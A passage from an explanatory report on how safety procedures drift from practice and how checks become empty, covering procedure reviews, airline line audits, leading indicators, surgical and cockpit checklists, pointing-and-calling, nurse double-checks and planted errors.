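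A compromise that would take 330 hours a year would be to go through the 40 most dangerous procedures on site and only read the other 360. *Human factors*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), similarly advises managers who want to reduce violations to start with the sets of rules that would be most dangerous to ignore.

Even a conscientious reviewer can check the wrong things. According to *De-Cluttering Safety*, a blog post by the consultancy Safety Action, most organisations review their safety documents every three to five years but mainly check that dates and references line up, though this is a practitioner's impression and not a measurement. HSE's *Procedures Audit Tool* lists other checks that can be done on paper, such as whether the steps are numbered and whether any step runs over a page break. These details matter to someone reading in poor light or through a visor.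 But a procedure could pass all these checks and still describe equipment that the plant no longer has, and HSE presents the tool as only one part of managing procedures.

### A desk review and a walk-through

A hypothetical procedure for switching a flammable solvent from one pump to a standby pump could be checked by desk review or by walk-through. In a desk review, an engineer reads it alongside the current drawings, related procedures and the plant's record of changes. In a walk-through, the engineer takes it to the pumps with two operators from different shifts. At each step, the operators point to the valve or gauge, show what they would do and explain when they do something else.

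| Problem | Would a desk review find it? | Would a walk-through find it? | What to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The procedure cites a withdrawn company standard | Yes | Probably not | The procedure |
| Another procedure gives a different pressure limit | Yes | Only if the operators use both | Whichever procedure is wrong |
| A valve got a new number during last year's modification | Only if someone updated the drawings | Yes | The procedure |
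| Operators cannot see the gauge from the valve, so they guess the pressure | No | Yes | The position of the gauge |
| The procedure needs two people, but the night shift has one | Probably not | Yes | The staffing, or the method after a new hazard analysis |
| Operators vent the standby pump first because it otherwise cuts out | No | Yes | The procedure, if an engineer confirms that venting is safe |
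| Operators skip the leak check when production is behind | No | Only if they admit it | The practice |

The desk review is better at finding conflicts between documents, so a plant needs both methods. The skipped leak check is the hardest problem to find, because operators who expect punishment will demonstrate the written steps. The engineer will then certify a procedure that operators follow only when watched. Observing routine work is one way to try to avoid this.

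After the walk-through, the plant may also need to change the procedure's format. HSE suggests asking whether the task is safety-critical, complex or rare, and whether the user is inexperienced. Someone new to the pumps may need step-by-step instructions, while a short checklist may be enough for an experienced operator on a routine job.

### Rules that pile up

Revalidation can also end with a procedure being withdrawn. Drew Rae and David Provan, the researchers whose ideas Safety Action's post discusses, have drawn attention to what they call safety clutter. WorkSafe Queensland's talk *Safety clutter and what to do about it* defines this as the accumulation of safety work that does not contribute to operational safety. Clutter can build up when two forms collect the same information, when managers extend a rule for one dangerous job to every job, or when a procedure is more detailed than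 the work requires.

Research in construction supports the idea that rules are easier to add than to remove. *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (Australian Institute of Health and Safety, 2026) reports that serious incidents often led to blanket requirements, even for work that did not carry the relevant risk. Some obsolete practices continued out of habit. One safety coordinator said of an outdated policy, "It is still there, but it does not match what we actually do now."

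If an organisation adds rules even slightly faster than it removes them, the total can grow large. Suppose an organisation has 100 rules, adds ten a year and withdraws 2% of the existing ones. After 20 years it will have about 233, and the total will level off only at 10/0.02, or 500. If it withdrew 10% a year, the total would stay at 100. NASA's expiry dates help because a directive lapses unless someone acts to keep it. But officials can renew a directive with little thought, and a useful rule can lapse because everyone was busy.

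A more serious objection to clearing out rules is that reviewers may drop steps that only seem unnecessary, as people who drift do. If a step matters in one job out of 1,000, reviewers who watch 100 jobs have about a 90% chance of never seeing it matter. They should find out why a step exists before withdrawing it, and repeat the hazard analysis if nobody remembers. Unlike drift, this process leaves a record of who made the decision and why.

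### What researchers have tested

There is reasonable evidence that bad rules are part of the problem. After a disaster, people usually tighten the rules, assuming that the rules were good and those who broke them were wrong. Peter Mascini asked staff at a coke factory, which makes fuel from coal, why they broke safety rules, and their reasons cast doubt on that assumption. He thinks an investigation after a disaster would probably have missed this, because knowing the outcome makes it harder to judge fairly who or what was at fault.

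There is much less evidence about remedies. Hale, Heijer and Koornneef (2003) were surprised by how little researchers had written about managing safety rules and keeping them appropriate. Ten years later, Hale and Borys still offered their cycle as a proposal for testing in the field. There appear to be no outcome studies of yearly certification or five-yearly hazard analysis, and none that compare walk-throughs with desk reviews. No controlled study appears to show that removing or rewriting rules improves compliance or prevents accidents. The case for doing so rests on expert advice, what staff tell researchers, and the fairly plausible idea that people take rules more seriously when the rules make sense.

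A single large plant could improve on this by choosing at random which procedures get a desk review and which get a walk-through. A year later, observers who did not know which review each procedure had received could count the procedures that still differed from practice in some important way. If 40% still differed after desk reviews and 20% after walk-throughs, about 80 procedures in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The observers would also have to judge whether the work was safe, because a plant can make a procedure match a dangerous practice.

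## Can watching normal work reveal drift before an accident?

Trained observers on routine airline flights often see crews depart from procedure, usually without bad consequences. An organisation can use their records to measure drift without waiting for an accident. It is less certain that measuring drift reduces it, because the airlines that reported improvements compared their results only with their own earlier ones.

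### Why incident reports miss drift

Incident reports give earlier warnings than accidents do, but staff file them only for events they find unusual. ICAO's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (2002), a manual from the United Nations' aviation agency, describes how crews develop shortcuts around clumsy procedures and poor equipment. Once a shortcut becomes normal, nobody thinks to report it. The AWACS crews over Iraq, for example, had no reason to report the handovers they skipped.

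Pilots fly by the book on test flights and in simulator sessions because they know someone is judging them, so these checks don't reveal drift. In 1994 Delta Air Lines wanted to find out whether its pilots used their teamwork training on ordinary flights, and University of Texas researchers put observers on 480 such flights, according to Flight Safety Digest's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) Provides Data on Threats and Errors* (2005). That work grew into the Line Operations Safety Audit, or LOSA, now the best-documented method of monitoring normal operations.

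### How an audit works

1. Management and the pilots' union agree to the audit and write to every pilot. ICAO advises airlines not to start without the union's support.
2. Observers, most of them pilots at the airline, train for two or three days. After one or two trial flights, they meet the trainers to correct differences in how they record events. Some airlines accept only observers whom both management and the union have nominated.
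3. The observer asks each crew for permission. If the crew refuses, the observer tries another flight.
4. The observer sits in the spare cockpit seat, takes few notes and interrupts only if the flight is in serious danger. The record contains no names, dates or flight numbers, and the airline promises not to use it for discipline.
5. The observer writes an account of the flight and codes three kinds of event. Threats are difficulties from outside the crew, such as storms or a controller's mistake. Errors are the crew's own departures from rules or intentions, including deliberate ones. Undesired aircraft states are risky situations that the crew has caused, such as flying at the wrong altitude.
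6. A small group from the airline and the union checks the records against the manuals and deletes any "error" that broke no actual procedure.
7. Analysts look for patterns and propose targets for change. The airline acts on them and repeats the audit, ideally after about three years.

In one example from Flight Safety Digest, a captain accidentally pressed the altitude-hold button twice, which switched the function on and then off. Neither pilot noticed until the aircraft had left its assigned altitude, and the captain then flew it back. An observer would code this as a procedural error that the crew missed, followed by an undesired aircraft state that they corrected. If anyone had filed an incident report, it might have mentioned only the wrong altitude.

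Checking the records against the manuals removes observers' mistakes, but it can hide gaps in the rules. A similar check on the AWACS crews might have deleted any record of their missing handovers, since skipping them broke no written procedure. LOSA partly guards against this by letting observers record a decision that no rule covers if it adds unnecessary risk.

### What observers find

*Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) summarises audits of more than 4,500 flights at 25 airlines. Crews made at least one error on about 80% of flights, and the average was about three a flight. In the wider archive, crews failed to notice or respond to about 45% of their errors. Only about a quarter of errors led to another error or an undesired aircraft state. The rates vary with the sample, and Flight Safety Digest reports errors on 64% of 1,310 flights by US airlines.

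Most errors therefore do no harm, even though crews miss many of them, so pilots often get no feedback when they skip a step.

By 2013 the archive had grown to more than 20,000 flights. James Klinect, who runs the company that collects the data, uses intentional non-compliance as a measure of procedural drift. *Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports that observers recorded such non-compliance on 49% of flights. Common examples were performing a checklist from memory and leaving out altitude callouts.

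The figures on unstable approaches are more worrying. An approach is unstable if, shortly before landing, the aircraft is still outside set limits for speed, rate of descent or position. Crews are often required to abandon such an approach and try again. About 4% of the flights had an unstable approach. Only 3% of those crews abandoned it, while 87% landed without trouble and 10% landed long, short or well off the centreline. A pilot who continues will therefore usually be rewarded with an ordinary landing, much as shuttle managers were with safe flights.

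Klinect argues that deliberate departures from procedure are dangerous partly because other errors accompany them. Flights with no intentional non-compliance had an average of 2.1 unintentional errors, compared with 3.9 on flights with one instance and 7.5 on flights with two or more. The number of outside threats was about the same, so harder flights don't seem to explain the difference. But careless crews may make more errors of both kinds. The coding could also create part of the link, because observers can't be sure what pilots intend and may treat a callout missed four or five times as one intentional error, even if the crew just forgot it.

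An audit is better at finding common departures than rare ones. ICAO recommends observing about 50 crews in a large fleet. Observers on 50 flights will almost certainly see a shortcut that pilots take on one flight in five, but they have about a 60% chance of missing one that pilots take on one flight in 100. Small fleets are even harder to audit. IranAir's second audit covered 126 flights, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, but only ten on each of three aircraft types. ICAO would treat results from so few crews as case studies.

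### What changed at Continental Airlines

Continental held its first full audit in 1996 and another in 2000. Merritt and Klinect quote Don Gunther, the airline's safety director, on what happened in those years. Gunther's *Threat & Error Management for Flight Test* (2006) gives somewhat different figures. ICAO describes an unnamed pioneer of the method, probably Continental, between 1996 and 1998.

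| Measure | ICAO, 1996–1998 | Merritt and Klinect, 1996–2000 | Gunther, 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable approaches | From 34.2% to 13.1%, a fall of 62% | Down 70% | Down 60% |
| Checklist errors | From 25% to 15%, a fall of 40% | "Sizeable improvement" in checklist use | Down 70% |
| Share of errors that crews caught | From 15% to 55% | Not given | Not given |

The accounts agree that performance improved, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. ICAO's figures come from only 100 flights. If half of them took place in each year, chance alone would produce a change in unstable approaches as large as the reported one about 1% of the time. If the checklist percentages are also shares of flights, chance would produce a change as large as the one reported for checklists about 20% of the time.

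Besides observing flights, the airline set up committees on checklists and unstable approaches, rewrote checklists, and trained all its pilots in managing errors. It also replaced the "perfect approach" in its manual with defined tolerances. The new tolerances could have made more approaches count as stable even if pilots flew no differently, although ICAO reports that the later audit used stricter criteria than the first.

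Without a comparison group, we can't know how much Continental would have improved anyway. Airlines also tend to target areas that looked bad in the first audit, and some of those will look better in the next one by chance. A stronger test would audit several fleets, share the results with a randomly chosen half and make the resulting changes there first, and then audit every fleet again.

### Do pilots behave normally while someone watches?

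Pilots sometimes follow procedures more closely when an observer is present, which the FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006) calls an "angel" performance. An audit will then underestimate how far practice has drifted. But crews do not hide every deviation, since observers saw intentional non-compliance on about half of flights and heard some crews openly discuss breaking a procedure.

Trust probably affects how much pilots hide. Lee and Lee (2023), in *Factors Affecting LOSA Data Quality*, asked 122 pilots at a Korean airline what would lead them to concentrate about as much on an observed flight as on an ordinary one. On a five-point scale, average agreement was 4.98 if the observer had never been a manager or examiner, and 4.92 if the union ran the audit instead of the safety department. The pilots were predicting their own behavior, and the survey did not measure how they flew.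 *State of the art LOSA*, a French review, says the promise of no blame may not fully cover deliberate violations, which would give pilots who knowingly break rules the most reason to behave differently when observed. The review also recommends talking to pilots after the flight, because an expert observer may assume that the crew's reasons are the same as the observer's own.

Observer effects distort a comparison between two audits less if they are equally strong in both. Gunther's slides suggest that pilots behave more normally in a second audit than in a first, presumably because they have seen that nobody was punished. That would make the second audit look worse, so Continental may have improved more than reported. But pilots who had learned the first audit's findings in training knew what observers would be looking for, which may have made the second audit look better.

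Aircraft recorders, which operate whether or not an observer is aboard, also showed a decline in unstable approaches. This is a good answer to the objection for approaches, but there was no similar check on checklist errors.

### What recorders add

Flight-data monitoring uses the aircraft's recordings of quantities such as speed, altitude and engine power. Software flags each flight where a value crosses a set limit, and analysts look for patterns by airport or aircraft type. It can cover far more flights than an observer, and it runs all year. But it can't detect a skipped checklist that has no effect on the aircraft's movement, or show why a crew approached too fast. Logs of how long people spend reviewing AI output would have a similar limitation.

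Recorders are especially useful for problems that no single crew can fix. Gunther describes how airlines pooled flight data and pilots' reports and identified several airports where traffic control or the surroundings tended to set aircraft up for an unstable approach. At Orlando, the airlines and controllers designed a new approach procedure together, though Gunther gives no figures for its effect.

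The OR Black Box records video and sound in operating theatres, along with data from medical devices, and analysts later code what happened. *First-year Analysis of the Operating Room Black Box Study* (Jung and colleagues, 2020) examined 132 keyhole operations at a teaching hospital and found medians of 20 technical errors and 138 distracting sounds per operation. Unlike a cockpit observer, analysts can replay a disputed moment. But cameras cannot show what a surgeon was thinking, and staff may worry more about a recording than about anonymous notes. The study had no comparison group of unrecorded operations, so it cannot show whether recording makes surgery safer.

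Coding recordings by hand is slow, and software could let hospitals check many more. Chan and colleagues, in *Detecting clinical medication errors with AI enabled wearable cameras* (2024), tested a system that compares the labels on drug vials and syringes as staff fill them. It detected 99.6% of mismatches and correctly passed 98.8% of matching pairs. But errors are rare. If one syringe in 1,000 contained the wrong drug, the system would raise about 12 false alarms for each real error. Staff could get used to dismissing its warnings, which would itself be a form of drift. Recognising a label is also much easier than judging whether a team paid attention to a checklist.

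### Leading indicators and how they go wrong

Chemical plants and refineries also try to detect weakening defences before an accident by tracking leading indicators, which measure the condition of those defences. Examples are the share of safety valves overdue for inspection and the number of alarms operators have switched off. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as a fire or a toxic release. The American Petroleum Institute's standard on process-safety indicators, first published in 2010, has four tiers. The top two cover larger and smaller releases, the third covers events that challenge a safety system, and the fourth covers everyday management, such as completing inspections on time. BP relied on injury rates, which measure little of this.

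A leading indicator is useful only while improving safety is the easiest way to improve the number. According to Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure. Suppose a plant has 200 safety valves, 20 of them overdue for inspection, and its manager earns a bonus for halving the backlog. The manager can inspect the ten valves that are easiest to reach or give ten valves a later due date. Either would cut the overdue share from 10% to 5% but could leave the ten most dangerous valves uninspected.

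Plants can make this harder by also reporting how many due dates managers have extended and how long the most dangerous valve has been overdue. Outsiders can retest a random sample, as engineers did with the pollution readings in Gujarat. Not tying bonuses to the indicator also helps, although managers who are never held accountable for a bad result may ignore it.

Monitoring normal work can have this problem too. The FAA asks whether an airline that improves its checklist adherence has also become better at detecting errors, or if the improvement is only cosmetic. Pilots can read out every item without looking at the instruments. A repeat audit should therefore count the errors crews catch as well as the checklists they complete.

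### What has to happen after a finding

An audit reduces drift only if someone uses it to change the work or the rule. Under the FAA's guidance, the share of crews who deviate is a first clue to which needs changing. If 5% of crews omit a callout, the problem may lie with those crews, but if 50% do, the procedure is probably at fault, perhaps because the callout comes when pilots are busy with something more important. A common shortcut can still be dangerous, as the unstable approaches show.

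The departments that must make any changes should be involved from the beginning. ICAO describes a large airline whose safety department put observers on its flights and collected good data. The flight operations and training departments felt threatened by being told what was wrong and were not very receptive. A few years later, the airline ran a successful Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) that those departments and the union owned jointly with the safety department.

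Even welcome findings can go unused. Klinect says airlines often hand them to managers who are "always fighting the latest crisis", and a problem that has not yet caused an accident never seems urgent. He recommends a separate review board, mainly of line pilots, to study the findings and propose solutions to senior management. Managers would still have to be willing to pay for the board's proposals.

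Some airlines have kept unstable approaches below 1% of flights. According to Klinect, they typically require the aircraft to be stable by 1,500 feet above the airport, which gives crews more time to correct their speed, and they ask pilots who fly an unstable approach why it happened. An anonymous LOSA cannot identify those pilots, so an airline also needs flight data or voluntary reports. It must keep the conversations from becoming disciplinary hearings, or pilots will stop explaining what happened.

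## Do checklists and pointing-and-calling keep checks from becoming empty?

Checklists and pointing-and-calling can reduce errors, but people can perform both without taking in what they are supposed to check, so results vary widely. A surgical checklist that apparently almost halved deaths in eight hospitals made no measurable difference across Ontario. At a children's hospital where two nurses had to check many medicines, the second nurse almost never checked independently. A check is hardest to fake when the next step is physically impossible without it, or when the second person must produce an answer before seeing the first person's answer.

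### How a check turns into a recital

For *Cockpit Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1993), researchers observed 42 airline crews from the cockpit on 72 flights. The crews didn't know what the observers were looking for. The researchers also interviewed 15 pilots and searched accident and incident reports.

Most airlines used the challenge-and-response method, in which the pilots first set up the aircraft from memory. One pilot then reads out each checklist item (the challenge), and the other looks at the control and replies. This provides two safeguards, because the pilots check completed work against the list and watch each other. With the alternative, a "do-list", the pilot reads each item and then carries it out, so nothing catches a skipped item.

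Crews lost these safeguards through small shortcuts. At night, some took out the checklist card but didn't switch on a light to read it. Others touched the card without taking it from its slot. Some pilots called out several items at once and got a string of answers. The pilot reading the list often kept looking at the card instead of the controls, while the other pilot gave the correct reply as soon as he heard the challenge.

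Such a checklist sounds normal to anyone listening. Before Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 crashed at Dallas-Fort Worth in 1988, one crew member called "flaps" and another answered "fifteen, fifteen, green light". The reply came in less than a second, which left little time to look, and the flaps were not extended. Laziness does not explain every empty check. Many of the pilots interviewed said they had at some time looked at a wrong setting and perceived it as the right one.

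Degani and Wiener recommend replies that state the actual value, because it is too easy to say "checked" or "set" without looking. They also advise pilots to touch or point to each control. They say airlines should put the most critical items first, before anyone can interrupt, and split up long lists (one type of list had 76 items before engine start). Airlines should repeat only a few "killer items", because crews may take an item less seriously if they check it several times. These suggestions are sensible and based on observation, but the researchers did not test them.

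### Spanair Flight 5022

On 20 August 2008, the crew of a Spanair MD-82 tried to take off from Madrid without extending the flaps and slats, the movable surfaces that give a wing extra lift at low speed. The plane stalled and crashed, killing 154 of the 172 people aboard.

*Lift Deficit* (Lacagnina, 2012) reports that the crew had already returned from the runway once because of an overheating temperature probe, and that the captain probably felt rushed. When the pilots reached the flaps, the last item on the "After Start" checklist, the captain asked the first officer to request permission to taxi, and they apparently never went back to that item. In the final check before takeoff, the first officer called out a flap setting of 11 degrees. BAAA, an accident archive, quotes the investigators' conclusion that this "was not a real check" of the instruments.

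The first officer had stated a value, as Degani and Wiener advise, but a pilot who knows what the value should be can recite it without checking it, as easily as saying "checked". The captain's colleagues described him as meticulous and said he followed procedures rigorously.

The checklist made the mistake easier. Spain's accident investigation agency, CIAIAC, explains in *Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft* (2011) that the airline's detailed manual split the flap item into five tasks shared between the two pilots, but the short checklist that pilots used in practice assigned the whole item to the pilot on the right. Other Spanair pilots said that crews typically put off setting the flaps, often because the request would have interrupted the captain. When Spanair changed its checklists, it did not compare them with the manufacturer's or assess the risks.

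An automatic warning should have sounded when the pilots advanced the throttles, but it did not, and investigators could not establish why. After a similar crash in Detroit in 1987, the manufacturer had recommended testing the warning before every flight. Spanair required a test only before the first flight of the day. A stricter checklist might have revealed the fault, but in another Spanish case CIAIAC found that the crew had not tested the warning even though the test was on their checklist.

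### How pointing-and-calling works

Japanese railway workers point at a signal or gauge and call out its state. Factories, building sites and hospitals have adopted the practice too. Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *ＫＹＴの手法*, a Japanese safety guide, gives the basic form:

1. Look at the object.
2. Stretch out the right arm, point at the object with the index finger and name it, still looking at it.
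3. Raise the hand to the ear while considering whether the object's state is really correct.
4. If it is, swing the hand down towards the object and call "Yoshi!" ("Good!").

The third step is a deliberate pause, and it is also the step an onlooker is least able to verify.

Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute tested pointing-and-calling in 1994 with a simple button-pressing task. Participants made 2.38 errors per 100 actions when they neither pointed nor called, 1.0 when they only called, 0.75 when they only pointed and 0.38 when they did both. Doing both cut errors by 84%. If pointing and calling each prevented a fixed share of errors independently of the other, the combined rate would have been about 0.32, close to the actual figure, which suggests that each contributes to the reduction.

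The experiment shows what the method can do when people follow instructions in a laboratory for a short time. A train driver may make the same gesture thousands of times, nearly always with the same result, and so has far more opportunity to stop paying attention.

### What later experiments found

*指差しが眼球運動に及ぼす効果* (Haga, 2007) lists four explanations for the effect of pointing-and-calling. Pointing may direct attention to the object. Using the eyes, ears, mouth and muscles together may make the check more reliable. Moving and speaking may keep workers alert. Finally, the gesture may delay their response enough to prevent a hasty mistake. Reaction times in *Laboratory experiment for verifying the effectiveness of “finger-pointing and call”* (Haga, Akatsuka and Shiroto, 1996) gave some support to this last explanation.

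To test the first, Haga tracked the eyes of 20 students as they compared shapes on a screen. Those who pointed looked directly at the first shape 95.7% of the time, compared with 75.2% for the others, and looked at it for longer. They were no more accurate, which Haga had expected because the task was easy enough to do without looking carefully. He had also expected that pointing would help students notice a small gap in the final triangle, but three of the ten who pointed noticed it, compared with two of the ten who did not. The groups were too small to rule out a real benefit, but the result suggests that people can look straight at something and still miss what is wrong with it.

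In another experiment, reported in *The effects of “finger pointing and calling” on cognitive control processes* (2013), 20 people judged pairs of digits by rules that could change from one trial to the next. Pointing and calling at the cue for the rule made them faster when the rules changed, but their accuracy stayed the same.

Kajita's (2017) undergraduate thesis at Osaka University, *タイムプレッシャーが指差呼称の効果と行動変容に及ぼす影響*, comes closest to showing how pointing-and-calling becomes empty. In the first experiment, the method still prevented errors under time pressure, although it did not improve memory. The second experiment recorded pointing, calling and looking separately. Under time pressure, participants kept pointing and calling, which a supervisor would notice, but later in the task they began to leave out the looking, which made the check useful. Kajita suggests that they may have skipped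 the looking deliberately to save time.

### What happens on building sites

The method can also go entirely unused. For the master's thesis *建設現場における「指差呼称」の実態把握と定着手法の思索について* (2021), Hamaguchi watched workers at a construction site in Osaka carry out 70 tasks that required pointing-and-calling, and they never used it. Every worker surveyed there and in Fukushima knew the method, and about 70% had received training in it. They said they skipped it mainly because nobody else used it, they were in a hurry or the job was short, and less because of embarrassment.

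Hamaguchi then trained managers to praise workers who used the method and correct those who didn't, and he visited the Osaka site himself to observe and coach. About six weeks after the training, workers used the method around 90% of the time. Two weeks after the experiment ended, when he watched from a nearby pavement, they used it about 60% of the time. That is still much better than zero, but another observation a year later would have been more informative. The workers' questionnaire answers showed no statistically significant improvement, and neither did a second experiment, in which Hamaguchi praised foremen by email for praising their crews.

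Railway companies have tried to convince staff that pointing-and-calling works. *Experience-based PC Learning System for Human Error Prevention by Point-and-Call Checks* (Shigemori, Sato and Masuda, 2012) describes software that lets staff experience five ways in which the method prevents errors. Trainees were more convinced of its value afterwards, but the researchers did not measure errors, so it is unclear whether the training reduced them on the railway.

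### Interlocks and other forcing functions

An interlock is a forcing function built into equipment. On a railway, an interlocking keeps a signal at red until the points ahead are in the right position. Hospitals use gas connectors of different shapes so that an oxygen hose won't fit a nitrous oxide outlet. Both devices work even when nobody is paying attention.

The following list ranks six checks from easiest to hardest to satisfy without thought. The ranking is a judgement based on the evidence in this section, since no one appears to have tested all six against one another.

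| Check | How someone can satisfy it without thinking |
|---|---|
| Tick or signature | Fill in the form later, or all at once |
| Spoken "checked" or "set" | Reply from habit |
| Second person confirms a known answer | Agree with the first person |
| Challenge-and-response with a stated value | Recite the expected value |
| Pointing-and-calling | Make the gesture without looking, or look without noticing |
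| Second person works out the answer separately | Copy the first answer, if it is available |

Interlocks are hard to place in this ranking because they don't need anyone to think. That is their main advantage, but they cover only the conditions their designers foresaw. A connector can stop a nurse from attaching the wrong gas but not from giving the right gas to the wrong patient. Staff can also bypass an interlock that slows them down, and a broken one may go unnoticed if everyone relies on it.

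An interlock can also block something necessary. If the F-15s over Iraq had been unable to fire without an answer from the officer aboard the AWACS, the two helicopters would probably have survived. But a pilot under attack with a broken radio could not have fired back. Designers therefore tend to provide an override, and someone then has to keep its use from becoming routine.

A weaker forcing function blocks the next step until a person does something that only represents a check. Software that requires a ticked box guarantees only that the box is ticked, and forced steps in interfaces for AI advice have the same problem. The Spanair aircraft had a similar weakness. Its automatic reserve thrust system could not arm while the slats were retracted, and the "Taxi" checklist told the crew to check that it was armed. The pilots had a clear sign that something was wrong, but nothing stopped them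 from continuing to the runway.

### Surgical checklists in eight hospitals and in Ontario

The best-known evidence for checklists comes from surgery. In 2009 Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues reported on a 19-item World Health Organization checklist they had introduced at eight hospitals in eight countries. The surgical team pauses before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. Among other things, team members confirm the patient's identity, introduce themselves by name, check that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics and count the instruments.

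The death rate fell from 1.5% of 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist to 0.8% of 3,955 patients afterwards. The share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%. The study had no comparison group, and staff may have been more careful because researchers were collecting data. But the teams did change how they worked. The share of patients who received all six safety measures the researchers tracked rose from 34% to 57%.

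Ontario's hospitals then adopted surgical checklists and had to report publicly how often they used them. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. Deaths within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The study was large enough to narrow the likely effect to between a 20% fall in the odds of death and a 3% rise, so a halving of deaths is very unlikely.

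One explanation for the disappointing result in Ontario is that many teams did not really use the checklist. Lucian Leape, a surgeon who studied patient safety, argued in an editorial published with the study that this was the most likely reason. Hospitals reported using the checklist in well over 90% of operations, but these figures were their own, and observers elsewhere have found a large gap between records and practice. According to the records at a children's hospital in Houston, teams completed the checks required before the first cut in every operation. When Shauna Levy and colleagues watched 142 operations there, teams carried out an average of four of these 13 checks and never completed them all.

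Leape's explanation is plausible, but Urbach and colleagues did not watch the operations, so nobody can confirm it for Ontario. It would also be too convenient a way for defenders to dismiss every negative result. Ontario's patients were at lower risk to begin with, which left less room for improvement. In the 2009 study, the fall in deaths was clearest at the four hospitals in poorer countries. At the four in richer countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been due to chance. The 2009 study may also have overstated the benefit because it had no comparison group.

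A Norwegian trial provides stronger evidence. Arvid Haugen and colleagues introduced the checklist in five surgical specialties at two hospitals, in random order, so they could compare specialties that had started using it with those still waiting. In results published in 2015, complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but the fall in deaths was not statistically significant. The checklist probably reduces complications when a hospital introduces it carefully. Ontario's experience suggests that requiring its use and relying on self-reported compliance is not enough.

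### Two nurses and one answer

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) describes a study in which researchers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with patients' records to find errors.

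The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses almost always did one, but only 36 of the checks, or 1%, were independent. In 92.5% of cases the check was "primed", meaning the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. For example, the first might say "this is 5 ml, isn't it?" and the second look at the syringe and agree.

These compulsory checks had no clear effect. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 21% higher. Only 36 checks were independent, too few for the researchers to tell whether independence helps. The result is evidence against double-checking as nurses usually do it, but not against second opinions in general.

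Where double-checking was optional, nurses did it for about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Nurses may pay more attention when they choose to double-check. But those who choose to may also be more careful in general, which would make double-checking appear more effective than it is.

In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019) found 13 studies, only three of them randomised, and concluded that there was too little evidence that double-checking beats single-checking. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit, defends limited use of independent checks in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. Its case is reasonable because a lack of good studies does not show that the checks fail. According to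 NursingCenter (2019), two of the three better studies in the review linked double-checking to fewer errors, and one found it better at catching the wrong vial.

Double-checks also take nurses away from other work. In the children's hospital, each took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older study in which double-checking lowered errors from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 doses. Together, these figures suggest that preventing one error could take about 120 hours of checking, though the estimate is crude because they come from different settings. That much checking may be worthwhile for a drug that can kill in a small overdose but wasteful for most others.

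### What makes a check independent

Adding a second person does not by itself make a check independent. Minoda (蓑田, 2017) reports in *効果的な安全（確認）行動を習慣化させる取り組み* that Nagoya University Hospital realised its double-check was a single check done by two people. The hospital changed the method and restricted it to certain tasks. Five months later, 87% of staff said they knew the new method and used it. On a trial ward, nurses also began pointing and calling when they gave out medicines, but the practice lapsed after new software and mobile devices changed their routine.

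The value of a second check depends mostly on whether the second person can reach a different answer. Suppose a nurse gets one dose in 100 wrong. If a second nurse works out the dose separately and misses one error in ten, one dose in 1,000 will still be wrong. If the second nurse hears the answer first and misses seven errors in ten, seven doses in 1,000 will be wrong, even though the number of nurses is the same. The second nurse should therefore work out the dose from the prescription and the patient's weight, and write it down before seeing the first nurse's figure.

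Separating the checks in time can also help. In *ダブルチェックの有効性を再考する*, Matsumura (松村, 2018) contrasts nurses with pharmacists. Nurses often look at the same label together, whereas one pharmacist collects the drugs and another later compares them with the prescription. The second pharmacist can also ask whether the prescription makes sense, for example whether the patient can safely take two of the drugs together. Two nurses who trust a wrong prescription will calculate the same wrong dose, even if they work separately. Similarly, the nuclear industry's peer reviewers at Davis-Besse shared the plant staff's mistaken beliefs about acid.

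Independent checks take time and staff, so an organisation that demands them everywhere encourages people to fake them. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (2026), a systematic review, lists several reasons nurses skip double-checks, including interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary. A hospital would probably do better to require a few truly independent checks for its most dangerous drugs, and to use barcodes or incompatible connectors where they can replace a human check.

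Even an independent checker can become careless if the work being checked is nearly always right. A nurse who has confirmed 500 correct doses in a row has learned to expect another, much as the Spanair first officer expected to see 11 degrees. Records of completed checks don't show this carelessness, and real errors may be too rare to expose it quickly, so some organisations plant errors for their checkers to find.

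## Can planted errors keep reviewers alert?

Planted errors are a good way to measure how well people check, and they probably help people find more faults of the planted kind. They may not help people find kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant. The best-studied example comes from airports, where software adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags.

### Why people miss rare faults

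People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search simulated luggage X-rays for a target. The volunteers missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one and about 30% when only 1% did, although they could look at each image for as long as they liked.

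Experts are also more likely to miss what they rarely see. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, they missed 12%. The sitting differed from clinical work in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But a difference in effort would presumably have narrowed the gap, because radiologists would try harder for patients who seemed real than for a study.

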